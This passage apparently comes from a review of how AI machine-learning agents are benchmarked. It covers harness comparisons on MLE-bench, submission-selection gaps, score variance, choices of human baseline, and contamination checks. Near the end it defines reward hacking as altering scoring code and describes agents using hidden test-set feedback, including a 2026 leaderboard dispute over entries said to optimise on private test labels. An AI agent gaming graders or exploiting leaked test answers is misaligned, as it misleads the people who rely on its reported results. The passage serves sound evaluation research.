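| Malena | 60.0 (55.6–64.4) | 62.5 (58.3–66.7) | 44.4 (37.8–51.1) | 17.8 (14.4–21.1) |
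| Arbor | 60.0 (56.7–63.3) | 45.8 (41.7–50.0) | 50.0 (45.6–54.4) | not run |
| AiScientist | 52.2 (46.7–57.8) | 47.1 (42.3–52.2) | 45.6 (40.0–51.1) | 20.0 (15.6–24.4) |
| MLEvolve | 50.0 (46.7–54.4) | 39.2 (35.0–42.5) | 26.7 (21.1–32.2) | 22.2 (17.8–26.7) |
| ScienceFlow | not run | 24.4 (18.9–30.0) | 34.4 (28.9–40.0) | not run |

No harness has a significantly higher medal rate than Malena with any model. The choice of harness still matters, since medal rates with GLM 5.2 range from 24.4% to 62.5% across harnesses. The features that published harnesses add did not improve on a plain session, and some seem to have lowered the medal rate.

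ScienceFlow's score of 34.4% in this table is puzzlingly low. Its developers reported 74.6% on the medium competitions with a preview version of the same DeepSeek model, and the list used here is mostly medium competitions. The repaired tasks, the hardware or the settings may explain some of the 40-point difference.

Settings alone can change scores by this much. With DeepSeek V4 Flash at its maximum reasoning effort, MLEvolve won no medals on a ten-competition subset. At medium effort it won medals in 25% of runs, because the model wrote much less per step and the harness got through 63 candidates per run instead of 19. Brilliantov and colleagues used medium effort for their comparison, but they knew their own harness best, and they list unequal tuning among their limitations.

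The exception is the weakest model, Gemma 4 31B, with which MLEvolve beat Malena by 10.5 percentile points (interval 6.4 to 14.7). MLEvolve also led by 4.4 points in medals, but that interval includes zero. Brilliantov and colleagues infer that weaker models still benefit from a hand-designed workflow that stronger ones no longer need.

The evidence in *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* that a harness helps weaker models more is not as strong as it looks. The harness's best component, which keeps short notes on every past attempt, raised the gold-normalised score by 7.9% for the weakest of three models and 1.6% for the strongest. But the strongest already scored 93.2, where 100 is the gold threshold, so it had little room to improve. The component closed 19% of the remaining distance to gold for the weakest model and 22% for the strongest. On GPU code, where the scale has no such ceiling,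 it raised speedups by 10.3% for the weakest model and 8.3% for the strongest.

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) also compared AIDE with two very simple methods, giving each method 24 hours on each of ten MLE-bench competitions. Random sampling asks the model for many separate programs and keeps the one with the best validation score. Sequential sampling works in batches and shows the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran without errors, whatever their scores. Sequential sampling did at least as well as AIDE in six competitions, and random sampling did so in two. AIDE and sequential sampling each won five medals, and random sampling won three. Six out of ten is close to what chance would produce, so the result shows only that AIDE's more elaborate search had no clear advantage.

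The AIRA2 results are more consistent with the other studies than they seem. Random sampling, best-of-N and AIRA2's weakened version all make the agent start over each time, and all three did worse than methods that let it continue from earlier work. In AIRA2, the medal rate fell from 57.8% to 45.9% when agents could no longer build on earlier programs. It is less clear whether an outer program has to organise that work. In the Malena experiments a single session could do it, but with only one GPU, while AIRA2 had eight to coordinate.

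### How the wrong file gets submitted

An agent that produces many candidates has to choose one to submit without seeing the hidden grades. Suppose it has written program A, which would be right 90% of the time on new data, and program B, which would be right 87% of the time. The agent tests each on a few hundred examples that it kept out of training. A happens to get difficult examples and scores 88%, while B gets easy ones and scores 91%, so the agent submits B.

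More candidates make this worse. The program with the highest validation score out of fifty is probably quite good, but its score is probably also partly luck. Adding candidates can also raise the quality of the best one, but never lower it. The selection gap is the difference between the best candidate and the submitted one. Brilliantov and colleagues measured it for each way of spending 24 hours, and the figures are mean percentiles on 29 competitions.

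| Method | Submitted | Best available | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One long session (Malena) | 69.3 | 71.2 | 1.9 |
| Continue from the latest solution | 64.7 | 66.9 | 2.2 |
| Continue from the best solution | 66.2 | 69.0 | 2.8 |
| Balance promising and neglected solutions | 66.9 | 70.9 | 4.0 |
| Best-of-N | 64.2 | 71.0 | 6.8 |

The best candidates from best-of-N and the long session were equally good. Almost all of the five-point difference between their submissions came from the choice of which candidate to submit. Brilliantov and colleagues suspect this is because the long session tests all its candidates on the same examples, while each fresh start in best-of-N creates its own test, so best-of-N has to compare scores from different tests.

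The gap can be larger when measured in medals. According to Hambardzumyan and colleagues, *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, a 2025 paper by Toledo and colleagues on the AIRA-dojo harness, found that choosing submissions by their hidden test scores would have raised medal rates by 9 to 13 points. Longer searches in that setup eventually made the submissions worse. Researchers attributed this to overfitting, meaning the agents had fitted their programs too closely to the validation examples.

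Hambardzumyan and colleagues tested that explanation. They used the same data split for every candidate, hid the answers from the agents and had separate software do the scoring. They used one hidden part of the data to guide the search and kept another until the end to choose the submission. When agents scored themselves, the mean percentile was 56.8 after 24 hours and 56.3 after 72. With the fixed test, it rose from 71.8 to 76.0. If the agents had overfitted to the first hidden part, using it to choose the submission should have given worse results than using the second, but the results were nearly the same. They conclude that inconsistent and faulty scoring had caused most of the earlier decline. Some programs, for example, had bugs that produced perfect validation scores, and one such score can mislead all the later work.

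A smaller gap between the best available candidate and the submitted one doesn't guarantee a better submission. When Brilliantov and colleagues made best-of-N start from a shared baseline and test, the gap shrank from 5.4 to 2.0 percentile points in 12-hour runs. But the best available candidate also got worse, falling from 68.0 to 63.3, and the submissions were no better than before.

### How much the score moves by itself

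Two runs with identical settings can end differently because language models choose their words partly at random, and an early choice affects everything after it. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs on the 500 software tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The same agent's score varies by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run one picks. Turning the model's randomness setting to zero did not remove the variation.

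How much a medal rate moves depends on how many competitions are in doubt. If an agent has a chance p of a medal in each competition, and the outcomes are independent, the standard deviation of its medal count is

√(sum of p(1 − p) over all competitions)

If an agent had an independent 50% chance of a medal in each of the 75 competitions, its medal count would have a standard deviation of 4.3, or 5.8 percentage points. If it were certain to win or miss a medal in 60 of them and had a 50% chance in each of the other 15, the standard deviation would be 1.9 medals, or 2.6 points. ScienceFlow's counts of 54, 53 and 51 medals look more like the second case. A lead of two or three points in a single run of the benchmark is therefore weak evidence that one agent is better.

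More runs make smaller gains detectable, but halving the gain quadruples the number of runs needed. *Identical Runs, Different Results* reports a calculation by Bjarnason and colleagues that detecting a two-point gain on SWE-bench Verified takes about nine runs, and a one-point gain about 36. Nine full passes through MLE-bench would take up to 16,200 GPU hours.

Published error margins can measure different things even when they use the same symbol. In comparing their system, AIRA2, with its rivals, Hambardzumyan and colleagues give margins of about five points for AIRA2's medal rates and 1.1 for a harness called CobraAgent. Treating all 90 runs as independent draws gives a margin of about five points, but it counts the difference between easy and hard competitions as noise. The 1.1 margin fits the spread among three complete passes, so CobraAgent's results may be no more consistent than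 AIRA2's.

How much results vary between runs also depends on the kind of work. *Automating ML for Science (2026)* repeated the same scientific machine-learning tasks with Claude Opus 4.6. On one benchmark, four runs changed the published result by 0.8%, 0.5%, 0.9% and −0.3%, so a single run could have shown progress or none. On Mars-Bench, the gains were all between 44% and 48%, because the agent used a stronger underlying model each time. Improvements from standard engineering mostly recurred in every run, while those that needed a new insight varied more.

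### Is retrying part of the skill?

There is a good case for counting retries. Engineers rarely get a model right the first time, and much of their work is running experiments and discarding the failures. The people on the Kaggle leaderboards also retried. Competitions often allowed five submissions a day, each scored on the public leaderboard, whereas an agent under the standard MLE-bench rules gets no score until it has finished. Retries can also be cheap. Brilliantov and colleagues estimate that a 24-hour Malena run with GLM 5.2 costs about $12 for the model and $24 to $85 for the hardware, far less than a day of an engineer's time.

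The case against is that a company couldn't use the hidden grader to identify successful attempts, as the benchmark did when o1-preview reached 34.1% with eight attempts. The company would have only validation scores to choose by. If those scores were any guide, its success rate would be somewhere between 16.9% and 34.1%, but pass@8 doesn't show where. The three independent Malena copies had a medal-winning file among their candidates in 60.7% of runs but submitted one in only 52.4%.

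The objection is weaker when the user can check the result. Anyone can time eight versions of a GPU program and keep the fastest correct one. In scientific work, one good result out of four may be enough if someone can confirm it on new data. But a company predicting which customers will return their shoes can't check the predictions before choosing a model, because the answers arrive weeks later.

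It seems right, then, to count every attempt an agent makes within a stated budget, as long as the agent also chooses what to submit. Choosing well takes skill of its own, as the comparison between Malena and best-of-N shows.

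## Choosing the human baseline

Comparing an agent with people requires knowing the time, hardware and number of attempts that each had. "The agent beats human experts" could refer to a student who worked for an afternoon or a team that worked for three months. A human baseline is the measured performance of specified people on the same task under stated conditions. Researchers have used Kaggle entrants, recruited experts, contest winners, record holders and programmers who wrote old code changes. The same agent can look superhuman compared with one of these groups and mediocre compared with another.

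### What a baseline has to specify

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. McCaslin and colleagues think it would be fairly easy to extend to tests of AI self-improvement. It requires developers who use a human baseline to describe who the participants were, how the testers recruited them and drew out their best work, how the participants performed, and how their test differed from the AI's. Developers without a human baseline have to explain why and offer another point of comparison. McCaslin and colleagues, citing Wei and others, note that some reports describe a model as "above human average" without defining the humans' level of expertise.

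For machine-learning engineering, a reader needs at least these facts:

- who the people were, how the researchers found them, and whether their pay depended on the result
- how long they worked, including any preparation
- what hardware, software and AI tools they could use
- what scores they saw while working, and how many tries they had
- whether the human figure is a median, a mean or a best result, and which of these the agent's figure is

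A paper can state most of this in a few lines. For *AwarenessBench* (2026), a test of language models' cognitive abilities, the researchers recruited 12 high-school students, 12 PhD students and 12 IT engineers. They told participants to expect at most about five hours of work. Participants could use pen and paper, calculators and dictionaries, but not search engines or chatbots. Everyone whose answers passed the quality checks got $70. A careful participant therefore earned no more than one who did just enough to pass, so the human scores may be lower than these people could have achieved.

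The choice between an average and a best result also has a predictable effect. If researchers pick n experts at random from a large pool and keep only the best result, that result will on average beat this share of the pool:

expected share beaten = n / (n + 1)

On average, one expert beats 50% of the pool, the best of two beats 67%, the best of three beats 75%, and the best of 24 beats 96%. Likewise, an agent's best run out of eight beats 89% of its own runs on average. Comparing an agent's best of eight runs with a person's only attempt therefore favors the agent, even if the two are equally skilled.

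*ResearchGym* (2026) compares agents with the best published human results and reports both the agents' average score over repeated runs and their best score. On one task, the average was 30.75 and the best of three runs was 80.4. On another, the average was 580 and the best was 1,407. The agents occasionally matched or exceeded the best human result, but on several tasks their average fell well short of it.

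### Kaggle entrants

Kaggle leaderboards are free for researchers to use and can hold results from more than a thousand teams. The best teams had good reason to work hard, since the 75 competitions in MLE-bench offered an average of about $26,000 each in prizes. Chan and colleagues use the private leaderboard because some entrants had fitted their submissions too closely to the public one. The private leaderboard ranks entries on data that gave entrants no feedback during the contest.

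These entrants chose contests that interested them, though, so the median entry could be well below or above a typical engineer's work. The developers of AIDE claimed in 2024 that it beat more than half of human competitors on a set of Kaggle contests. Chan and colleagues tested models from that time on MLE-bench and found that the models beat the median entry in only about 10% of competitions. They conclude that their competitions are harder. A claim that a model is better than the median Kaggle entrant therefore means little unless the reader knows which contests were used.

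Working conditions also differed, with some differences favouring the entrants and others the agent. Entrants had more time and saw scores as they worked. But Kaggle's free GPU had 16 gigabytes of memory and the agent's has 24, although many entrants used their own machines. The agent's newer tools also make a medal harder to interpret. If it wins one in a 2018 contest by adapting an image model published in 2023, part of the credit belongs to the people who built that model. Chan and colleagues account for this by rating how complex each competition is for an engineer today. The ratings help a reader judge the work involved, but the medal thresholds are still based on scores achieved with older methods.

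Chan and colleagues checked their remade test sets with both example and gold-medal submissions, and both gave results consistent with the human leaderboard. This makes large errors unlikely but can't rule out small ones, and in a crowded contest a small change in score can move an entry by dozens of places.

Comparisons with Kaggle Grandmasters need particular care. The title requires five gold medals, and in 2024 o1-preview averaged seven across MLE-bench's 75 competitions. But MLE-bench applies medal thresholds to every competition, including some in which Kaggle did not award medals. Some of the agent's medals therefore come from competitions in which no human could have won one. Chan and colleagues list this among their caveats.

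The other comparison is their remark that only nine people have ever won medals in 75 different competitions. That number mostly reflects how long a career is. Someone who entered a competition every two months and won a medal every time would need more than 12 years to collect 75, while an agent can enter all 75 on the same day. A medal rate of 70% should be compared with the share of competitions in which a top competitor would win medals, and the number of people with 75 medals doesn't show that share.

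### Recruited experts

Recruiting people lets researchers test them under the same conditions as agents. RE-Bench, which Wijk, Lin and colleagues published in 2024, compared agents with human experts on seven research-engineering tasks. Six of the tasks concern language modelling, according to *MLRC-Bench*, so the comparison covers a narrow part of the field. The main result was that agents did better than people on small budgets and worse on large ones. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own, cites RE-Bench as an example of this pattern in *Expenditure Horizon*. A likely reason for the pattern is that an agent can have a first version running while a person is still reading the code, but then runs out of useful ideas sooner.

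The agents in RE-Bench are two years old. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compares people with much newer models on eight unpublished tasks, including selecting training data for a language model and fine-tuning an existing model. It is designed to measure skill at choosing experiments separately from skill at coding. Each contestant, whether a person or a model, only describes experiments and interprets the results. The same coding agent, based on Claude Opus 4.8, does the programming for every contestant and isn't told whether its instructions come from a person.

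The 24 experts had research experience related to their tasks and had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Before starting, each did 4 to 16 hours of paid reading in the field. At least two experts attempted each task under the same limits as the models, with 40 hours of compute on one H100 GPU and 120 hours of wall-clock time. The experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. The best human attempt at each task became the baseline.

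Jaffe and Sherburn compare contestants by how much computing they need to reach the same score:

compute multiplier = GPU hours the expert needed / GPU hours the model needed

If two runs end at different scores, the comparison uses the weaker run's final score. It counts the weaker run's whole budget, but only the hours the stronger run took to reach that score. Claude Opus 5.5 has a multiplier of 2.3 on the seven tasks it did not refuse, meaning it needed roughly 17 GPU hours where the expert needed 40. The 95% interval for the multiplier is 1.15 to 4.37, so the model's time could range from about 35 hours down to 9 for the same 40 expert hours.

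The comparison favors the humans, because it sets the model's average over six runs per task against the best human attempt. But the best of two or three people is still a modest standard. By the formula above, that person would beat 67% to 75% of similar experts on average, and another group of recruits would have set a different standard. The interval accounts for chance in the choice of tasks and in the model's runs, but not in who signed up. The result is good evidence that Opus 5.5 chooses experiments better than most such experts would under these limits, but much weaker evidence about how it compares with the best researchers in each field.

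*TasteVal* also gives some evidence that newer agents keep improving their solutions for longer. Only 21% of GPT-5's runs improved their solution after the first 30 GPU hours, compared with 43% for the newer Claude Fable 5.1. The budget at which people overtake agents, if there still is one, has probably grown, though the separate coding agent in *TasteVal* prevents a direct comparison with RE-Bench.

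A baseline also stops being valid when the task changes for only one side. Jaffe and Sherburn made versions of four tasks in which the model didn't know how its work would be scored, and Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The experts had never attempted those versions and might have done worse too, so the 0.54 is a lower bound and does not show that the model is half as efficient as an expert on unclear tasks.

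### Winners and record holders

The best human result on a task sets a much higher standard. *MLRC-Bench* gives the top entry in each of its seven research competitions a score of 100 and the organisers' starter solution a score of 0, using a linear scale like RE-Bench's. Where its developers had to create a new test set, they reran the top human solution on it if they could obtain the code. The agent and the human are then scored on the same examples, which is better than comparing an agent's score on new data with an old leaderboard.

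Most of the best agent's 9.3 average came from one competition, rainfall prediction, where its score of 43.1 contributed 6.2 points. On three other tasks, it scored within about a point of the starter solution. Each score is the best of eight attempts, so a typical attempt probably did worse. An agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet had or tied for the best score on four of the seven tasks, but averaged −5.2 because it scored −94.7 on a task about making a model forget data.

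All of these models are from 2024 or early 2025. A table of *MLRC-Bench* results on a Stanford University website lists seven agents, the same number the original paper tested, so the 9.3% is best read as a historical figure. Even for its time, it shows only how far agents were from first place. Most human entrants also finished behind the winner, and the scale doesn't show by how much.

Public records are a similar kind of baseline, but they also show progress over time. In the NanoGPT speedrun, contributors compete to train a small language model to a set quality as fast as possible on eight H100 GPUs. *Evidence on AI R&D Progress from NanoGPT* (METR, 2026) counts 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026, which cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. Researchers can start an agent from any of these records and compare its progress with people's progress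 from the same point.

They have to choose that point carefully. If it is too old, the agent may have seen the later records in its training data. If it is too recent, other agents may already have found the easy gains, since four records from late 2025 and early 2026 are credited to an AI system alongside a person. The records also omit failed attempts, which makes human progress look easier than it was.

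### Expert reference patches

Some benchmarks measure agents against a single piece of human work. Each task is based on an expert's patch, a code change that made a real software project faster. The agent gets the code as it was before the patch and tries to match the expert's speedup. GSO, SWE-Perf and SWE-fficiency together contain 740 such tasks.

This only works if the patch actually makes the program faster. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, reran every patch three times on each of four types of Google Cloud machine. The machines had the same amount of memory and number of virtual processors, but their processor types came from different makers and years. The table shows how many patches passed in all 12 reruns.

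| Benchmark | Patches | Always faster than the old code | Always met the benchmark's own rule | Median change in running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSO | 102 | 91 | 39 | −54.2% |
| SWE-Perf | 140 | 48 | 11 | −0.03% |
| SWE-fficiency | 498 | 470 | 411 | −56.0% |

Passing all 12 reruns is a demanding standard, and a patch can fail a benchmark's own rule and still be useful. GSO, for example, normally requires a speedup of at least 1.2-fold on every selected test. Most of its patches made the code faster on every test, but many fell short of 1.2-fold on at least one.

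SWE-Perf has a more serious problem. The typical patch barely changes the running time, so even a little noise can make a gain look like a loss, although SWE-Perf's measurements were the steadiest of the three. An agent that "matches the expert" on such a task may have achieved nothing, because the expert's patch has no measurable effect on that machine.

Agents often match or beat the expert patches that are sound. Chen, Sun and colleagues looked at the 450 GSO and SWE-fficiency tasks whose patches had passed every rerun. On 384 of them, at least one of ten public agent submissions matched or beat the expert. A single agent does far less well. The best of the eight agents they compared across both benchmarks reached the expert's level on 41% of all GSO tasks. On the 66 of the 450 tasks where none of the ten submissions matched the expert, the best attempts typically achieved 85% to 88% of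 the expert's speedup.

An expert's patch may fall short of the best a human could do, because the developer may have stopped once the code was fast enough. A second expert might have beaten it too. The developer may also have done more of the job than the agent. Chen, Sun and colleagues point out that performance work usually starts with finding out which part of a large program is slow and worth changing, whereas agents in these benchmarks often receive the relevant code or a test that exposes the problem.

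### Reading one result against different people

The example below uses invented results from a Kaggle-style contest with 1,200 teams and a starter program whose AUC is 0.80. An agent works for 24 hours, costs $60 including the machine, and reaches an AUC of 0.86. An expert costs $120 an hour, also including the machine. The last column divides the agent's improvement over the starter program by the human improvement.

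| Human comparison | Human AUC | Agent's improvement relative to theirs |
|---|---|---|
| Median entrant | 0.84 | 150% |
| Last bronze medallist (120th place) | 0.88 | 75% |
| Expert with eight hours | 0.85 | 120% |
| Expert with $60, or half an hour | 0.81 | 600% |

The agent's developers could correctly say that it achieves six times as much as an expert for the same money, and a critic could correctly say that it can't win a bronze medal. Neither statement would tell a company whether to use the agent.

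The winner of the equal-money comparison also depends on the budget. The agent wins at $60. At $960, which pays for eight hours of the expert's time or 16 runs of the agent, the agent might reach only 0.865 if most runs find the same improvements, but that still beats the expert's 0.85. At $9,600, the expert has 80 hours and might reach 0.89, while the agent is stuck at 0.87.

### Equal time, equal money or normal work

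Researchers disagree about which conditions should be the same for people and agents. Equal time is the simplest rule, and it's reasonable if both spend most of their time waiting for the same GPU. But a 24-hour limit is one uninterrupted run for an agent and three working days for an engineer. Recruited experts may also need much of an eight-hour limit to understand unfamiliar code, while someone who has maintained that code for two years could start at once. *TasteVal* reduces this handicap by giving experts paid reading time beforehand, although they knew only the general subject of their task while they read.

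METR argues for equal money, including the cost of experiments, because an AI laboratory has to choose between spending on people and spending on agents. It proposes a measure called the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which the two make equal progress:

agent's improvement for $H = human improvement for $H

H is the spending level above which a person becomes a better buy than the agent. In the invented contest, it lies between $960 and $9,600. The measure also accounts for the fact that an agent that beats a person for $1,000 may not double its gain if it is run twice. METR compares the work to picking apples. An agent that can reach only the low branches picks them quickly but finds them bare on a second run, while a person who can climb keeps picking.

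To estimate how much human work it takes to improve the NanoGPT speedrun, METR interviewed two prolific contributors. Their answers imply about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500, for each 1% improvement. METR then ran several models, starting from a record set in March 2026, and spent more than $10,000 in total. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise when the researchers measured those models' final programs again. The horizons ranged from $0 to $3,000, which pays for about 20 hours of human work at $150 an hour. Newer models may well have longer horizons.

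Two interviews are weak evidence for the human cost, and the horizon depends directly on that cost. Suppose an agent's gains stop at 1.2%. If people need $2,500 for each 1% improvement, the horizon is $3,000. If they need $5,000, it doubles to $6,000. The agent's improvement is 1.2% in both cases, which is why METR expects the size of the improvement at the crossing point to be more stable than the dollar figure.

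The cost of running agents also changes. In *TasteVal*, a small technical change that reused earlier text more efficiently cut the cost of running the tested models about fivefold without affecting their measured performance. A cost comparison therefore goes out of date even if neither people nor agents improve, so it should include a date and a list of prices.

*TasteVal* gives agents and experts the same amount of computing and the same maximum time on the clock, but it doesn't match their spending or working hours. The average cost per run was $282 for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for an expert, including a salary of $119 an hour. Jaffe and Sherburn suggest that agents could do considerably better with the same money as the experts, which is plausible but uncertain. When they made Opus 5.0 think for longer between experiments, at 53% more cost, it became an estimated 1.38 times as efficient, but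 the interval, from 0.86 to 2.18, includes the possibility of no gain.

Researchers who prefer to compare agents with people under normal working conditions have to decide whether those people may use AI. Banning it, as *AwarenessBench* did, keeps the model's ability out of the human score. But many engineers now use AI at work, so a ban means testing them under conditions they seldom face. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), which covers other kinds of task, let 424 paid participants consult AI tools as long as they did not rely on them exclusively. Such a baseline will rise whenever the tools improve, even if the people learn nothing, so researchers need to record which tools the participants had.

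An AI wrote all of the *TasteVal* experts' code, but they had to think about experiments without AI help. This setup suits a test of how well people choose experiments, but it doesn't provide a baseline for unaided engineers or for engineers who use AI however they like.

METR expects people who use AI sensibly to outperform both people alone and agents alone, but acknowledges evidence from 2025 that AI help can make people's results worse. It thinks an experiment comparing people with and without AI would be very informative but hard to organise.

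### Which baseline fits which claim

The right comparison depends on what someone wants to claim.

| Claim | Comparison that could support it |
|---|---|
| The agent would have done well in this contest | The contest's own leaderboard, on the original test data |
| The agent does as much in a day as an expert | Recruited experts with the same code, machine and hours, average against average |
| The agent chooses better experiments | Experts with the same computing budget and the same help with coding |
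| The agent has gone beyond the best human work | The winning or record solution, rerun on the same machine and test data |
| The agent is a cheaper way to improve a program | Costs and results for both at several budgets |
| A company could replace an engineer with the agent | An engineer with the usual AI tools, working on the company's own problems |

A medal rate comes closest to supporting the claim about contests, although the test data were changed. It can't support the claim about a day's work, because the entrants had far longer than a day. *TasteVal* was built to test the claim about experiments and supports it for Opus 5.5, at least against experts like those recruited for it. None of the baselines above fits the claim about replacing an engineer, because none measures engineers working with their usual tools on problems they already know.

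## Leaked answers and broken rules

A comparison between an agent and people is fair only if the agent earned its result by working on the task. A score can rise without any gain in skill in three main ways. Contamination means the task or its solutions were in the model's training data. Test-set feedback means information from the hidden grading data reaches the agent while it is still working. Reward hacking means raising the measured score without doing the intended task, for example by altering the scoring code. These are like a student studying the exam answers beforehand, having the examiner mark every draft, or changing the mark sheet.

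Researchers can usually see test-set feedback in the harness's code and reward hacking in the log of what the agent did. Contamination happens before the run begins, so they have to infer it from the results.

### Solutions in the training data

Chan and colleagues acknowledge that models may have trained on all the public material about MLE-bench's contests, including winning solutions and the examples in the new test sets. In an early experiment, they showed GPT-4's base model the first few rows of data from Kaggle's beginner contest on the Titanic, and it reproduced several more. They also tried to test Gemini 1.5 Pro, but the service kept blocking its replies as "recitation". Such a filter may also react to common boilerplate, so the blocking is only weak evidence of memorization.

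An agent can obey the ban on writing down memorized answers and still recall which approach won. Chan and colleagues looked for signs of this in three ways.

They first measured how familiar GPT-4o's base model was with each contest:

familiarity = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

Here pᵢ is the probability the model gives the i-th word or word fragment of a document, given everything before it. A model tends to give higher probabilities to text it has trained on. For each contest, Chan and colleagues averaged this measure over the main page and the five most popular discussion posts, typically written by winners. They found no correlation between this average and the agent's score. The test is fairly weak, since famous contests may be more discussed and also harder, which could hide a benefit from memory.

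They then rewrote all 75 descriptions to remove the contest's name and any mention of Kaggle. GPT-4o's medal rate was 8.5% with the original descriptions and 8.4% with the rewritten ones. The standard errors were 0.6 and 1.0 points, so the 95% interval for the drop runs from about −2.2 to 2.4 points. Recognising the description could therefore account for over a quarter of the original score without the test detecting it. They also left the data unchanged, so a model might still recognise a contest from its column names or a folder of whale photographs.

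Finally, they compared the code of every medal-winning submission with the 50 top public notebooks for its contest, using Dolos, a plagiarism detector that compares sequences of code elements and ignores variable names. No submission reached 60% similarity, the threshold for human review. A separate tool searched the agents' logs for broken rules and flagged 14.1% of o1-preview's medal-winning submissions as written by hand, but human reviewers found that every flag was a false alarm.

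Chan and colleagues conclude that contamination had little effect on their results, but they make no claim about later models. That caution is justified because GPT-4o often failed to produce a valid file, and knowing a winner's plan is of little use to an agent that can't carry it out. A stronger model could benefit more from remembering the same plan. Newer models may also have trained on solutions written by earlier agents. For example, hundredwz's submission of results for LoongFlow, an agent on the MLE-bench leaderboard, linked to public code for the contests in which the agent had won medals.

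Some developers now deliberately train models on Kaggle contests. Yang and colleagues took their training tasks from MLE-Dojo, a collection that includes MLE-bench, and held out other contests for testing. Their nine-billion-parameter model also raised its average percentile from 23.9 to 32.8 on DSBench, which shares no tasks with that training set. The training evidently taught it more than the answers to particular contests. But DSBench also uses Kaggle contests, and material about them may have been in the underlying language model's earlier training data.

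#### Two newer similarity checks

*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* repeats the search for copied code with much stronger models. Brilliantov and colleagues compared their agent Malena's code with 1,350 human solutions to the 30 contests they used.

Brilliantov and colleagues changed how Dolos measures similarity, because its usual score can miss partial copying. Suppose an agent's file has 200 code elements, all copied from a notebook that has 2,000. The usual score divides the number of shared elements by the total in both files, counting shared ones once, which gives 10%. They divide by the number in the shorter file instead, which gives 100%. The 2024 check, which used a 60% threshold, could have missed a case like this.

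They flagged a pair of files only if both its overlap and its longest matching stretch exceeded the 95th percentile for pairs of human solutions. None of the 924,750 pairs met both conditions. The 99th-percentile overlap was 2% between Malena's code and human code, compared with 45% between human solutions. Most of these pairs came from different contests, which lowers the typical overlap, but the check also covered every pair from the same contest. The result is strong evidence against word-for-word copying from these 1,350 solutions.

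The second check used an embedding model, which turns pieces of code into lists of numbers so that pieces with similar content get similar numbers. This time the researchers compared only solutions to the same contest. On one measure, the median similarity was 0.773 between Malena and human solutions and 0.735 between pairs of human solutions. At the 99th percentile, the human pairs were more similar, at 0.968 compared with 0.919 for Malena. Brilliantov and colleagues focus on the upper end because copying would appear there. But Kaggle entrants often build on one another's notebooks, so the most similar human pairs probably include copies, and Malena's lower score is only weak evidence that it didn't copy.

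Neither check can detect a strategy that the agent remembers but codes afresh. In a contest on diagnosing eye disease, Malena used soft pseudo-labels with two different language models, treating its own uncertain predictions on unlabelled images as extra training data. Brilliantov and colleagues call this independent rediscovery, but note elsewhere that the technique is common on Kaggle. The models may have learned it from Kaggle posts, and the code would look the same either way.

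They also argue that a model relying on memory should do nearly as well when it writes a program in one reply as when it can run code, but performance is much worse with a single reply. This is evidence against the model recalling complete programs. It is only weak evidence against the model remembering strategies, because an agent still needs to run code to make a good strategy work.

### Contests newer than the models

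A more direct protection is to use contests that opened after the model's training data ends. Pinchuk did this in TML-bench. The earliest of its four contests opened in late October 2025, and none of the ten models had a training cutoff later than June 2025. The agents had no internet access, and the hidden answers were outside their workspace. The agents had 4, 10 or 20 minutes to produce a submission. For each model, contest and time limit, Pinchuk reports the median of the first five successful runs.

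MiniMax-M2.1 had the best overall result on all four contests. On a task of predicting shop visitor numbers, its median error with a 20-minute limit was 0.065, compared with 0.108 for GLM-4.7-Flash. The middle half of GLM-4.7-Flash's runs ranged from 0.070 to 0.222, so a user could have got a good forecast or a very poor one. More time didn't reliably help, as the median result got worse at least once as the limit increased in 17 of the 40 combinations of model and contest. The 20-minute runs also had different instructions, which focused on a standard tree-based method, so the effect of time can't be separated from that of the instructions.

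Pinchuk included only models that completed five successful runs in every setting, so the fact that all ten did so is not evidence of how often a typical model succeeds.

TML-bench shows that these models can build working predictors for contests that didn't exist when their main training data ended. It is hard to square with the idea that agents can only replay solutions they have read. But it doesn't show how much contamination has raised scores on older benchmarks. To estimate that, the same agents would have to attempt old and new contests of similar difficulty:

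estimated inflation = score on old contests − score on matched new contests

Pinchuk's suite has no matched old contests, and its overall scores are relative to the other models tested, so the subtraction isn't possible. Its time limits are also far shorter than MLE-bench's 24 hours.

New contests can also resemble old ones. One of the four involves predicting which bank customers will leave, a standard data science exercise that the models have probably seen many times. Datasets invented for a test can be less familiar. The cutoffs also refer only to pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Five of the ten models came out in December 2025, after the earliest contest had opened, and their later training stages may have used material from after the cutoffs.

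### Feedback from the hidden test set

Anyone who runs MLE-bench has the hidden answers on their own computers. The benchmark's software prepares the test sets there and includes a command that grades a single file. The agent isn't supposed to see the grade, but a developer can easily connect that command to the agent's search.

Even a pure guesser would gain from this. Suppose an agent writes 100 programs that would each be right 90% of the time on new data, and the hidden test has 1,000 examples. The standard deviation of a program's measured accuracy is

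√(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000) = 0.0095, or 0.95 percentage points

If the programs' errors were independent, the luckiest of the 100 would score about 92.4%. The agent's test score would rise by 2.4 points without any improvement on new data. Real programs share many mistakes, which reduces the gain from luck, but an agent can also use each grade to decide what to try next. Human entrants got no feedback from the data that decided their medals.

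In February 2026, this became a dispute about the official leaderboard, starting with the entries from Disarray and LoongFlow. Under hundredwz's submission for LoongFlow, another GitHub user objected that "the agent optimizes directly on private test-set feedback".

At the time, the leaderboard had a column headed "Known Leakage", and both entries had a tick in it. The maintainers explained in a footnote that some tasks were partly exploitable. For submissions after 24 April 2025, they ticked the column only when developers themselves reported that their agent used leaked test labels, so an entry with a dash could still have used them. The maintainers later moved both entries to a separate table of additional submissions.

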